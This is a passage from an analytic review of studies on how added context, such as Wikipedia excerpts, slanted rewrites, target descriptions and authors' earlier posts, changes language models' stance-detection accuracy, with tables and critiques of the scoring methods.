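| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.4 (−12.4 / −14.9) | 77.4 (−12.6 / −15.7) | 63.4 (−2.4 / −1.1) |
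| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1 (−0.2 / −1.2) | 81.7 (−5.3 / +12.1) | 68.9 (−5.7 / −5.3) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.6 (−6.4 / −2.6) | 65.4 (−9.2 / −14.0) | 45.7 (−2.6 / −7.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.5 (−3.4 / −6.1) | 74.3 (−1.4 / −1.6) | 58.7 (−0.3 / −3.5) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72.5 (−3.2 / −3.1) | 81.7 (−1.8 / +7.1) | 71.7 (−2.2 / −2.8) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 (−3.2 / −3.8) | 84.3 (−0.8 / +8.2) | 70.1 (−0.9 / −1.8) |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1 (−9.1 / −9.4) | 80.9 (−3.8 / +4.5) | 74.1 (−2.5 / −5.4) |
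| Claude 3 Haiku | 64.4 (−7.5 / −9.0) | 83.6 (−7.3 / −9.6) | 71.8 (−1.7 / −5.1) |
| WS-BERT | 83.9 (+0.2 / +0.2) | 80.9 (+1.0 / +1.1) | 70.9 (−1.2 / −2.3) |

Accuracy fell in all 24 pairings of a language model with a dataset. The average fall was 4.4 points, and half of the falls were about 3 points or less. The smallest, 0.2 points, is about two tweets out of 800, which is too small to be meaningful by itself. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall in every pairing, although the pairings are not independent, because all the models read the same 12 excerpts.

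Some of the other passages did more damage. The next table averages the change in accuracy over the three datasets.

| Model | Wikipedia | Web search | Rewritten to oppose | Rewritten to favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −9.1 | −12.0 | −17.8 | −17.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.7 | −6.2 | −10.0 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −6.1 | −6.1 | −2.4 | −4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.7 | −2.0 | −5.7 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.4 | −2.2 | −4.3 | −2.1 |
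| Qwen2.5-32B | −1.6 | −1.4 | −3.8 | −0.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | −5.1 | −6.0 | −7.8 | −5.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −5.5 | −4.5 | −13.5 | −3.3 |
| WS-BERT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

For every language model except Qwen2.5-3B, the hostile rewrite lowered the score at least as much as any other passage. The average drop across the eight models was 8.2 points with the hostile rewrite and 5.4 with the favorable one. One possible reason is that the original entries already read as mildly favorable, so the favorable rewrite changed them less.

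The exception is Qwen2.5-3B, whose accuracy on SemEval rose by 4.6 points with the hostile passages. About 57% of the SemEval test tweets oppose their target, so a weak model can gain accuracy just by answering "against" more often. Qwen2.5-3B's macro F1, which drops when a model overuses one label, fell by 0.8 points.

The largest loss reported in the paper's abstract, 27.9 points of macro F1, also comes from a hostile rewrite, which lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on SemEval from 46.3 to 18.4. With unmodified Wikipedia text, the same model lost only 1.1 points on that dataset, so the 27.9 figure is a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary encyclopedia entry.

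The drop in performance is also too large to be explained by the model copying the passage's stance alone. A model that answered "against" for every SemEval tweet would have an accuracy of 57.2 and a macro F1 of about 22. Llama-3.2-3B did worse on both measures, with an accuracy of 47.1.

Larger models generally lost less. Qwen2.5-32B lost 1.6 points on average with the Wikipedia text, while the two 3B models lost 6.1 and 9.1. But within the Qwen family, nearly all the improvement came between 3B and 7B, and the 14B model did slightly worse than the 7B. These results don't show that the effect would vanish in a much larger model.

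WS-BERT's results barely changed, whichever passage was added. This could be simply because it was trained with passages, not because it is a different kind of model.

### Gains in macro F1 on P-Stance

On P-Stance, four models lost accuracy with the Wikipedia text but gained macro F1, in one case by 12.1 points. Across all four kinds of passage, macro F1 rose in 15 of 96 comparisons, all on P-Stance, and accuracy fell in all 15.

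The likely cause is how invalid answers were scored. P-Stance allows only "favor" and "against", but a model may answer "neutral" anyway. Nguyen and Kim treated such answers as invalid but did not explain how they counted them in macro F1. Common scoring software averages F1 over every label that appears in the correct labels or the model's answers. A single "neutral" would then add a third label with an F1 of zero, and a model with an F1 of 81 on each of the two real labels would score (81 + 81 + 0) / 3 = 54.

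GPT-4o mini's result looks just like this. Its accuracy without a passage was 80.9, two thirds of which is 53.9, and its reported macro F1 was 53.8. Nguyen and Kim computed macro F1 for each target and then took the average. If a model gave invalid answers for $k$ of the three P-Stance targets, its score should therefore be roughly

$$\text{macro F1} \approx \text{accuracy} \times \left(1 - \frac{k}{9}\right)$$

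The scores of all eight models without a passage fit this pattern to within about 1.2 points.

| Targets with invalid answers | Macro F1 as a share of accuracy | Models that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2/3 | GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B |
| 2 | 7/9 | Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-32B |
| 1 | 8/9 | Claude 3 Haiku |
| 0 | 1 | Qwen2.5-3B |

This explanation is an inference from the published scores, and Nguyen and Kim do not mention it. If it is right, a passage can raise macro F1 simply by stopping a model from answering "neutral". For example, Qwen2.5-32B gained 15.9 points of macro F1 with the hostile passages but lost 2.4 points of accuracy. Those figures are consistent with a model that gave invalid answers for two targets without the passage and for none with it.

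The same artifact can exaggerate a loss. The largest fall in macro F1 with unmodified Wikipedia text was 15.7 points, for Llama-3.2-3B on P-Stance. Judging by its scores, the model appears to have given invalid answers for two targets before the text was added and for all three afterward. Averaging only the two real labels would shrink the fall to about 11 points. Invalid answers might also explain part of the same model's collapse on SemEval, where they would add a fourth label. Accuracy is the safer measure here because it does not depend on how many labels are averaged.

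### Adoption rates

Nguyen and Kim tested whether each model was following the passage, which lower accuracy alone does not show. They took the stance label that the model had given the passage itself and checked whether the model used that label for tweets more often once the passage was in the prompt.

Write $M(x \mid t, T)$ for the label that model $M$ gives to text $x$ when it also receives passage $t$ about target $T$, and $M(x \mid \varnothing, T)$ for its label without a passage. Let $s$ be the model's label for the passage itself, $g(x)$ the correct label of the text, and $P$ the proportion of texts about the target that meet a condition. The *net adoption rate* (NAR) is the rise in the share of texts that receive the passage's label:

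$$\text{NAR}(t,T) = P\big(M(x \mid t,T)=s\big) - P\big(M(x \mid \varnothing,T)=s\big)$$

The *harmful adoption rate* (HAR) considers only the texts that newly receive the passage's label. It is the share for which that label is wrong minus the share for which it is right:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{HAR}(t,T) = {} & P\big(M(x \mid t,T)=s,\; g(x)\neq s,\; M(x \mid \varnothing,T)\neq s\big) \\ & - P\big(M(x \mid t,T)=s,\; g(x)=s,\; M(x \mid \varnothing,T)\neq s\big)\end{aligned}$$

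Suppose a model classifies 100 tweets about one target, first alone and then with a passage it reads as "against". Without the passage, it labels 40 of the tweets "against". With the passage, 20 more switch to "against" and 5 switch away, for a total of 55. The net adoption rate is 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15. Of the 20 tweets that switched to "against", 13 do not oppose the target and 7 do, so the harmful adoption rate (HAR) is 0.13 − 0.07 = 0.06. The 5 tweets that switched away do not count toward HAR, whether the switch corrected their labels or made them wrong.

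With two labels, a harmful adoption rate of 0.06 means that the 13 wrong switches lower accuracy by 6 points, because each one replaces a right answer. With three labels, the drop can be smaller, because a wrong switch may replace an answer that was already wrong, as when the model changes its label for a supportive tweet from "neither" to "against".

The formulas for sentiment are the same, but $s$ comes from the tone the model assigns to the passage. A positive passage counts as "favor", a negative one counts as "against", and one that is neither counts as "none".

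Nguyen and Kim computed both rates for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku on the three datasets, for 12 combinations of model and dataset. The mean NAR was positive in 11 combinations for stance and in 10 for sentiment. The mean HAR was positive in all 12. The models therefore tended to move toward the passage's label, and most of the moves were mistakes.

The nearly equal counts for stance and sentiment do not show which one mattered, because a passage that supports its target usually also has a positive tone, and the two measures may largely count the same switches. The rates also do not prove that the passage's attitude caused the switches, since almost any disturbance of mostly correct answers will produce more switches to wrong answers than to right ones.

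When the passage was longer, "favor" also made up a larger share of the tweets that a model labeled either "favor" or "against". Length did not correlate with how often models answered "none" or with how much their performance changed. The experiment used only a few dozen passages, so the link with "favor" could reflect other differences between long and short passages.

### Asking the model to reason first

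Nguyen and Kim tried chain-of-thought prompting with the same four models. The prompt told the model to integrate the passage but added, "do NOT automatically adopt the stance of it". In the zero-shot version, the model then reasoned step by step. In the few-shot version, it first saw one worked example for each permitted label, with reasoning Nguyen and Kim had written for that target and kind of passage. A second prompt then asked for the final label.

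Even with zero-shot reasoning and a warning, the passage lowered performance in most cases. The largest average loss in macro F1 was 16.7 points, for Claude 3 Haiku on COVID-19-Stance. With the ordinary prompt, the same model lost an average of 14.2 points on that dataset, so reasoning and a warning did not reduce its loss.

Worked examples may have helped a little. The largest average loss with few-shot prompting was 9.5 points, for GPT-4o mini on COVID-19-Stance, compared with 12.1 for the ordinary prompt. Each loss is measured from the same prompt's score without a passage. Nguyen and Kim introduced the reasoning and the warning together, so their separate effects are unknown. Still, the warning's failure resembles what happened when Li, Zhao and colleagues told models not to rely on tone.

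### Fine-tuning with the passage

Further training worked better. Nguyen and Kim fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices whose shared dimension is called the *rank*. Nguyen and Kim used a rank of 16 or 32 and trained a separate set of added weights, or adapter, for each combination of target and kind of passage, making three passes over the training tweets.

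The results cover 48 cases for each rank. The table compares performance on the same target with and without the passage, at rank 32.

| | Before tuning | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change in accuracy | −3.28 | +0.34 | −0.62 | −0.41 |
| Cases with lower accuracy | 32 | 17 | 27 | 25 |
| Mean change in macro F1 | −2.21 | −0.99 | −1.25 | −0.59 |
| Cases with lower macro F1 | 31 | 26 | 28 | 25 |

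After fine-tuning, the passage seems to have been more useless than harmful. Nguyen and Kim concluded that fine-tuning reduces the harm without fully removing it, since 25 of the 48 cases remained below the score without a passage, but chance alone would give about that many. The mean changes were also close to zero, while individual cases typically varied by about two points. At rank 16, the final averages were even closer to zero, at −0.07 for accuracy and −0.43 for macro F1.

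They also describe a steady improvement over the three passes, which the averages do not fully support. Mean accuracy was highest after the first pass and then slipped. The standard deviation of accuracy did shrink, from 6.59 points before tuning to 1.86 at the end for rank 32.

Two features of the design make this an easy test for the tuned models. First, it apparently excludes the deliberately slanted passages. With two models and 12 targets, the 48 cases leave room for only two kinds of passage, and the mean change in macro F1 before tuning, −2.21, matches the results for unmodified Wikipedia and web-search text. Second, each adapter was trained with the same passage attached to every tweet, so it could learn to cancel that passage's fixed influence or to ignore the passage. The design does not test whether a tuned model would cope with an unfamiliar passage.

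### Choosing the background for each tweet

Earlier work had found that Wikipedia could help a language model. Li, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Stance Detection on Social Media with Background Knowledge*, introduced KASD (Knowledge-Augmented Stance Detection), which selects background for each tweet instead of attaching one passage to a whole target. It works in four steps:

1. For each target, it collects the ten most relevant Wikipedia pages and divides them into sections of about 400 words.
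2. It scores the sections by how well their words match the tweet and the topics that people discuss in connection with the target, and discards those with low scores.
3. ChatGPT reads each remaining section beside the tweet and either summarizes what is relevant or answers "None", in which case KASD drops the section.
4. ChatGPT also rewrites the tweet, spelling out abbreviations, slang and hashtags.

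The last two steps make KASD very different from Nguyen and Kim's setup. For one tweet with a hashtag about not voting for Hillary Clinton, the filter returned "None", so the model classified the rewritten tweet without any Wikipedia text. In Nguyen and Kim's experiment, every tweet about Clinton came with the same background.

The following F1 scores are for ChatGPT (a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5) with and without KASD. The SemEval scores cover only the targets Hillary Clinton, the feminist movement and legalization of abortion.

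| Test | ChatGPT alone | With KASD |
|---|---|---|
| SemEval, worked examples | 69.8 | 71.5 |
| P-Stance, worked examples | 83.1 | 83.2 |
| COVID-19-Stance, worked examples | 69.3 | 71.6 |
| SemEval, zero-shot | 68.7 | 71.2 |
| P-Stance, zero-shot | 81.5 | 82.5 |
| VAST, zero-shot | 62.3 | 67.0 |

Every average rose, though the first P-Stance average combines a gain on Joe Biden with losses on Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. The averages also combine the effects of adding Wikipedia summaries and changing the tweet. When KASD supplied the summaries but left the tweet unchanged, ChatGPT scored 81.3 on P-Stance with worked examples, below the 83.1 it had scored alone. On VAST, the summaries by themselves raised its score from 62.3 to 66.8. This difference makes sense because VAST has thousands of targets, many of them obscure, while ChatGPT presumably already knew plenty about Biden, Sanders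 and Trump. Most of the scores for ChatGPT alone come from an earlier paper, so small differences may reflect the setup.

KASD did not help every model. In the study that introduced FACTUAL, Li and colleagues report lower scores for LLaMA-2 with KASD than with a plain prompt, 72.9 against 79.9 on P-Stance and 43.4 against 68.5 on VAST. They took the KASD scores from earlier work, so the prompts and model versions may differ, but the 25-point gap on VAST is too large to ignore.

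*MSME* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence that filtering matters. Its system retrieves web text about each target, then a language model picks out the parts relevant to each post and reasons about them. Without this second step, GPT-3.5's F1 fell by 2.9 points on SemEval, 3.8 on P-Stance and 3.4 on Weibo-SD, a set of Chinese comments on news events. GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost 1.9 to 3.2 points.

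Zhang and colleagues also mixed in an equal amount of text unrelated to the target. Without the filtering step, this lowered GPT-3.5's performance by another 1.7 points on SemEval, 1.5 on P-Stance and 4.4 on Weibo-SD. With the filter, the drops were 0.4, 0.6 and 1.6 points. So a passage can lower performance without expressing any attitude toward the target.

Filtering can also add interpretation to the background passage. In one example, the target is "climate change is a real concern" and the tweet claims that a single volcano pollutes more than humanity ever has. The model that chose the final label received two facts about climate change from the filter, followed by a restatement of what the tweet suggests about volcanoes. Neither KASD nor MSME separates the effect of the passage from the effect of having a language model read the post beforehand.

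### Models released since 2024

Nguyen and Kim tested eight models, all from 2024 and none of them its developer's largest. No published study appears to have repeated their experiment on models from 2026. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* tests 2026 models, including GPT-5.6, which reached a macro F1 of 78.1 on VAST, but its prompts contained no background passage.

*Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* (Beck, Yazdani and colleagues, 2026), the closest later test, reports that short, model-written descriptions of the target usually improved the answers of four mid-sized open models.

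## When context helps and when it misleads

Beck and colleagues found that short descriptions of the target improved stance classification, while Nguyen and Kim found that encyclopedia text made it worse. Both findings may hold, because different kinds of background bear on a tweet's stance differently. Other posts by the same author may be evidence of what the author meant, whereas a neutral definition of the target only clarifies the question, and an encyclopedia entry's attitude toward the target is irrelevant to the answer.

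Bayes' rule makes the distinction more exact. Write $y$ for the stance, $x$ for the classified text and $c$ for the context. For a reader who reasons well,

$$P(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\;P(x\mid y,c)\;P(y\mid c)$$

The factor $P(y\mid c)$ is the probability of the stance before the reader sees the tweet, and the author's earlier posts or party can change it. The factor $P(x\mid y,c)$ is the probability that someone with that stance would write those words. Facts such as Univision's quarrel with Donald Trump can change a reader's estimate of this second probability.

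An entry's praise or criticism of the target should hardly affect either factor, because the person who wrote the tweet did not write the entry. At most, a hostile entry might be weak evidence of public opinion, and that evidence is the same for every tweet about the target. The same entry can also explain an allusion, so it may help the model with one tweet and mislead it on another.

### A vaccine supporter who attacks one vaccine

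Beck and colleagues mention a user who supports vaccination in their biography but tweets against a specific vaccine. The biography is useful if the target is vaccination in general, because it suggests that the user objects to one product and not to all vaccines. It should count for little if the target is that specific vaccine, since the tweet already shows the user's stance.

Suppose 90% of people with such biographies support the vaccine, so the odds of support are 9 to 1. The user then posts a plain attack on it that opponents are 50 times as likely to write as supporters. The odds become 9 to 50, or a 15% chance of support. If the user had posted something vague that both sides were equally likely to write, the odds would stay at 9 to 1 and "favor" would be a sensible guess about the user's view. A model that gives the biography the same weight in both cases will get the plain attack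 wrong.

*Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of this kind in restaurant reviews. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to predict star ratings, with and without the reviewer's earlier reviews. One customer wrote of a first taste of Chinese food, "wow this tastes like it was just cooked for me", and gave four stars. The model given only this review predicted four stars, but the model also given the customer's earlier reviews, mostly long complaints, predicted one.

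For one SemEval tweet about family planning in foreign aid, the correct stance toward atheism was "favor", and only the model that saw the author's earlier complaints about religious groups got it right. When Soni and colleagues put authors' earlier tweets into a prompt instead of fine-tuning, the model's F1 for stance on SemEval rose from 68.4 to 70.4, but its F1 for sentiment on another set of tweets fell from 65.8 to 64.8. Few tweets in either set came with any history, so these averages are weak evidence of how much history can help.

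### Labeling the author instead of the text

Some researchers want to know what an author believes, whether or not a particular post reveals it. In *Predicting User Stances from Target-Agnostic Information using Large Language Models*, Loh, Wong and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o 50 tweets from each of 500 users, none of which mentioned the target. Using only these tweets, the model predicted users' stances with a balanced accuracy (the average of the recalls for the two labels) of 85% for Donald Trump, 75% for racial equality and 68% for wearing masks, compared with 50% for guessing.

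People's other posts therefore contain evidence about their views. But one of Loh and colleagues' example tweets is about hair care. An annotator following the SemEval rules would label it "neither" for the target Trump, whoever wrote it, while a researcher studying users would still want the author's stance.

The largest reported gains from context come from a study of this second task, *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (Sucu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The study used posts from an old politics forum whose members had stated their affiliation. The correct label for a post was its author's side, left or right. A model first summarized each user's other posts in a profile, and seven models then classified 200 posts with and without the profiles.

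| Model | Accuracy, post alone | Accuracy, with profile | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 35.5 | 74.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.5 | 72.0 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 37.0 | 66.0 | 29.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 34.5 | 63.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.0 | 60.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.5 | 67.0 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.0 | 53.5 | 17.5 |

Guessing at random between left and right would score about 50%. The models scored lower than that on posts alone, probably because the prompt also let them answer "unknown", which was never correct. Part of the gain may therefore come from models choosing left or right more often.

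The profile also had a field for the user's political leaning, which a model could copy as its answer. Copying would be a good strategy in this dataset because every post by a user has the same correct label. Sucu and colleagues do not report how often the profile's leaning alone matched the correct label, so it is unclear whether the models combined the profile with the post or ignored the post. In a dataset that labels each text separately, copying would produce the same kind of error that a slanted passage does.

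They also varied which posts went into the profile. With 10 posts per user, accuracy was 66.2% when they chose the posts with the most political vocabulary and 63.3% when they chose posts at random. With 20 random posts, accuracy was 70.6%, about the same as the 70.2% for 50 political ones. Each figure is based on at most 250 classified posts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

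Human annotators can also rely too heavily on context. *ConStance* (Joseph, Friedland and colleagues, 2017) had crowd workers label 562 tweets about the 2016 US election under six conditions. Workers saw each tweet alone or with one type of context, such as the author's profile, registered party or two earlier political tweets. Only 43% of the tweets got the same majority label in all six conditions.

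Workers who saw the party agreed more often than those who saw only the tweet, but they also found stances that the text did not indicate. After inspecting 90 disputed tweets, Joseph and colleagues concluded that these workers often made mistakes because they paid too little attention to the text. Annotators can thus reach high agreement by relying on the same cue.

*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) found that language models judged political statements more positively when the prompt attributed them to Austria's Greens or Social Democrats, and more negatively when it attributed them to the conservative People's Party or the far-right Freedom Party. In an earlier experiment, human coders reacted only to the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party.

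### Six kinds of context

Beck and colleagues compared context about the author with context about the target in a single experiment. They used SemEval-2016, COVID-19-Stance, WT–WT and a new set of 3,750 German tweets about government measures against COVID-19, about 80% of which are neutral. The models were GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI, Qwen2.5-32B from Alibaba, Gemma3-27B from Google and Ministral3-14B from Mistral. Each received the tweet alone or with one of six additions:

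- the author's username
- the author's biography
- up to ten other tweets by the author, chosen for their similarity in meaning to the classified tweet
- a short description of the target
- a comment giving context for the specific tweet
- all of these together

GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and comments, each limited to 200 tokens. For a description, it received only an instruction to describe the topic briefly. For a comment, it received the tweet and the topic with the instruction "Do not interpret the tweet, just provide contextual information".

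The table shows the average change in macro F1 across the four models, first zero-shot and then with ten worked examples. Each change is relative to the same kind of prompt without context. The German data did not include authors' other tweets.

| Context | German COVID-19 | English COVID-19 | SemEval-2016 | WT–WT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Username | −2.75 / −1.32 | +2.80 / +1.09 | +0.19 / +1.06 | −2.87 / +0.95 |
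| Biography | −1.43 / −0.19 | +2.73 / +1.53 | +1.45 / +0.36 | −4.02 / −5.61 |
| Other tweets | n/a | +4.45 / +0.79 | −0.03 / −5.17 | −3.20 / −6.47 |
| Target description | −0.35 / +1.93 | +3.52 / +2.94 | +5.10 / +3.95 | +3.51 / +0.20 |
| Comment on the tweet | −4.12 / −3.32 | −0.95 / −0.43 | −2.18 / −2.58 | −3.61 / −5.40 |
| All together | n/a | +4.67 / +3.36 | −2.66 / −3.51 | −2.36 / −2.82 |

Target descriptions raised the average in seven of the eight settings. On SemEval without worked examples, all four models gained 3.2 to 6.3 points. Beck and colleagues suggest that the description helps a model connect an indirect reference to the target.

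That may be right, but the models presumably already knew who Hillary Clinton was and what atheism means. The description might help them use this knowledge, or it might just shift their answers toward a label they had chosen too rarely, since every tweet about a target comes with the same text, as with WS-BERT. Counts of each label with and without the description would help separate these explanations.

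A description can also include facts that the tweet's author couldn't have known. WT–WT contains tweets about mergers written while the outcome was uncertain, but one description says that CVS Health completed its purchase of Aetna in November 2018. A model that labels a tweet "support" because of this is classifying the outcome rather than the author's prediction. Even so, in the zero-shot tests on WT–WT, the descriptions raised three models' scores by 4 to 6 points and lowered GPT-OSS-20B's by 0.6.

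Comments on the tweet being classified lowered the average score in all eight settings, but the effect of context varied widely between models in some settings. On the English COVID-19 tweets, three of the four models gained from the comments in the zero-shot test, but Qwen2.5-32B lost 9.1 points. Other tweets by the same user had almost no average effect on SemEval because Ministral3-14B gained 9.9 points and Gemma3-27B lost 9.6.

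For GPT-OSS-20B, Beck and colleagues also counted how many answers the context corrected and how many it made wrong. On SemEval without worked examples, descriptions corrected 13% of all answers and made 8% wrong, while comments corrected 17% and made 14% wrong. The comments therefore contained plenty of useful information, but the model could not reliably separate it from the rest.

Knowing the author's profession or party did not help either. For the German tweets, the team labeled authors as politicians, journalists, scientists or ordinary citizens, and labeled many of them with a more specific group, such as a party. Adding either label lowered macro F1 in 15 of 16 combinations of model, prompt type and label, with the largest loss, 6 points, for Qwen2.5-32B. Because 80% of the tweets were neutral, an author's affiliation would rarely reveal a tweet's correct stance, even if it revealed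 the author's opinion.

### Comments that interpret the tweet

The comments may have hurt stance classification because GPT-4o mini interpreted the tweets despite the instruction. In one example, a user asks New Jersey's governor to reopen schools, and the comment describes the user as "questioning the continued closures of schools". This is a fair reading, but it nearly states the user's stance. When GPT-4o mini misreads a tweet, the second model receives the mistake as if it were background information.

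Beck and colleagues tested this with a *lexicon*, a list of English and German expressions that attribute an attitude to someone. It includes verbs such as "criticises" and "endorses", phrases such as "expresses doubt", and words that mark irony. They found at least one of these expressions in 42% of the comments for the German tweets, 40% for the English COVID-19 tweets and 49% for SemEval, but only 9% for WT–WT, where the targets are mergers.

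They then measured how the comments had changed GPT-OSS-20B's macro F1 on tweets with and without a match.

| Dataset | Zero-shot, match | Zero-shot, no match | Ten examples, match | Ten examples, no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German COVID-19 | −5.02 | −3.50 | −2.41 | −2.52 |
| English COVID-19 | +0.69 | +4.76 | +4.29 | +9.66 |
| SemEval-2016 | −0.80 | +3.46 | +3.53 | +1.40 |
| WT–WT | −5.92 | −6.46 | −1.10 | −2.68 |

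In the zero-shot tests, stance classification was worse for comments with attitude words on all three datasets where such comments were common. The gap was about four points on SemEval and the English COVID-19 tweets. When the prompt included worked examples, the gap remained only on the English COVID-19 tweets and reversed on SemEval.

The results fit the explanation but do not prove it. GPT-4o mini may use such words mostly for ironic or ambiguous tweets, which could be harder to classify whatever the comment says. The lexicon also does not distinguish correct interpretations from wrong ones. Even comments with no words from the lexicon lowered the zero-shot score by 3.5 points on the German tweets and 6.5 on WT–WT, so something else about the comments must also lower it.

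Interpretation need not do harm. The filter in *MSME* also restated what tweets implied, and models did better with it than without it.

### What other tweets do to neutral ones

An author's other tweets are the most direct evidence of their opinion among the six kinds of context. This also makes them risky, because someone who often posts about masks may have a clear position and still write a tweet that does not express it.

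Beck and colleagues examined answers that were right without the other tweets but wrong with them. On the English COVID-19 data, 96% of these new errors were "favor" or "against" in the zero-shot tests, and 91% were in the tests with worked examples. About a third of the tweets in this dataset are neutral. If the models had replaced right answers with random wrong ones, about a third of the errors would have been "none".

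The other tweets made the models more likely to answer "favor" or "against". Beck and colleagues conclude that the models assigned a stance to neutral tweets, although the counts also include any tweets that switched between "favor" and "against". On SemEval, 76% and 72% of the new errors were "favor" or "against", not far above the share random errors would produce.

We can learn little from the same test for comments on the German tweets, because most of these tweets are labeled neutral, and a neutral tweet can only be mislabeled as positive or negative. Positive and negative labels made up 92% of the errors that comments introduced in the zero-shot tests.

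### Why a description helped where Wikipedia did not

Nguyen and Kim and Beck and colleagues both tested Qwen2.5-32B on SemEval without worked examples, with opposite results.

| | Nguyen and Kim | Beck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Added text | Wikipedia excerpt | Model-written description, at most 200 tokens |
| Macro F1 without it | 67.2 | 65.6 |
| Change with it | −1.8 | +6.2 |
| Place in the prompt | After the tweet | Before the tweet |
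| How the prompt introduces it | As information that "can be helpful" | Under the label "Target description" |
| Tweets | 1,249 from the test set | 859 that were still online |

The gap between the two changes is 8 points, and passage length is not a promising explanation for it. A long passage might distract a model from the tweet, but Nguyen and Kim found no correlation between a passage's length and the change in performance. Beck and colleagues found no consistent decline in performance as the amount of text from an author's other tweets grew. In their zero-shot test on the English COVID-19 data, the shortest quarter and the longest quarter of these additions both gave larger gains than the middle half. Neither result rules out a benefit specific to very short descriptions.

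The descriptions may also be more neutral than Wikipedia. Nobody has measured this, because Beck and colleagues did not ask the models for the stance or sentiment of the descriptions. Even so, a difference in neutrality is unlikely to explain the whole 8-point gap. When Nguyen and Kim had the Wikipedia text rewritten to oppose the target, Qwen2.5-32B lost 6.2 points instead of 1.8. Deliberate hostility thus increased the loss by 4.4 points, and an ordinary entry is less slanted than the rewritten text.

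The web summaries in Nguyen and Kim's experiment are an even closer comparison. GPT-4o mini wrote these too, and for SemEval the request was simply to summarize the target. The main difference is that it searched the web first. With these summaries, Qwen2.5-32B's score fell by 2.1 points, so text from the same model, written for nearly the same request, had the opposite effect. The web pages may have added opinions or irrelevant details.

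This makes the prompt a more likely explanation. Nguyen and Kim encouraged the model to use the passage and put it last, just before the answer, whereas Beck and colleagues put the tweet last. Neither team tested the other's arrangement on its own texts.

Beck and colleagues could use only tweets whose metadata they could still retrieve, which excluded 79% of SemEval. The remaining tweets are probably not much easier to classify than the full set, because the share opposing the target fell from 49% to 44% and Qwen2.5-32B's score without context was close to the one Nguyen and Kim had found. They could still be tweets for which a description is especially useful. On the English COVID-19 tweets, where the loss was 83% and the label shares changed more, Qwen2.5-32B gained only 1.8 points from a description.

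Smaller differences may also contribute. Nguyen and Kim used a version of the model compressed to 4-bit weights and did not restrict its output, while Beck and colleagues allowed only the permitted labels. To find the cause, a researcher would have to test each text with each prompt on the same tweets.

### Messages that could change the author's mind

Context can also affect the stance itself if the writer reads it before forming an opinion. In *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied this using 1,821 Reddit conversations about the AI models DeepSeek, Claude and Llama. They hid a user's final message and had GPT-5.2 predict that user's stance from the rest of the conversation. Another model then revised the last message that someone else had written, and GPT-5.2 predicted the user's stance again.

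The average predicted stance for the original conversations was 0.179, on a scale where −1 is negative, 0 is neutral and +1 is positive.

| Revision of the other person's message | Change in average stance | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −0.007 | −4.0% |
| Explanation addressing the user's concerns | +0.031 | +17.5% |
| New arguments in favor of the target | +0.080 | +44.8% |
| Replacement with a persuasive meme | +0.088 | +49.3% |

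The relative changes look large because the starting average is close to zero. An increase of 0.080 equals the effect of 8 users in 100 moving up one step, from negative to neutral or from neutral to positive, with the rest unchanged. In 1,200 further conversations on nuclear energy, the keto diet, universal basic income and the SpaceX share offering, added arguments raised the average by 0.061 and paraphrases lowered it by 0.003. So the prediction depended much more on the content of the message than on its exact wording.

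This is not necessarily a mistake, because the prompt asked for the user's stance after the conversation and told the model to consider how the arguments and tone might influence that stance. A good argument might also persuade a real person. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the predictions with real people's reactions, so their results do not show whether the model overestimated or underestimated the effect.

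The passages in Nguyen and Kim's experiment could not have had such an influence, because the researchers added them years after the tweets were written. Zhang and colleagues labeled their original conversations with another prompt, limited to the stance in the user's own messages. With that prompt, a revised reply from someone else could still clarify what the user was responding to, but its persuasiveness should not affect the label.

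## How to test whether the passage's attitude causes the change

Nguyen and Kim attribute part of the lost accuracy to the stance or sentiment that a model perceives in the passage. This is a causal claim with three premises:

1. The model labels some texts differently once the passage is in the prompt.
2. More of its answers move toward the passage's attitude than away from it.
3. They move because of that attitude, so the same passage with the opposite attitude would have moved them the other way.

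The accuracy figures support the first premise, and the mostly positive net adoption rates (NAR) support the second. But a disturbance unrelated to attitude can make both NAR and the harmful adoption rate (HAR) positive, so these rates are weak evidence for the third premise.

The two rewritten passages are better evidence. On P-Stance, Claude 3 Haiku lost 18.0 points of accuracy with the hostile rewrite and 2.4 with the favorable one. Both rewrites had the same topic, source and place in the prompt, and the test set has nearly as many supportive tweets (1,032) as opposing ones (1,125). Distraction by extra text alone would not easily produce such a gap. Llama-3.2-3B, however, lost 17.8 points on average with either rewrite. It may have followed the attitude of each rewrite, or any added text may have confused it. Counts of "favor" and "against" answers under each rewrite would help distinguish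 these explanations, but Nguyen and Kim do not report them.

### Why random switches make HAR positive

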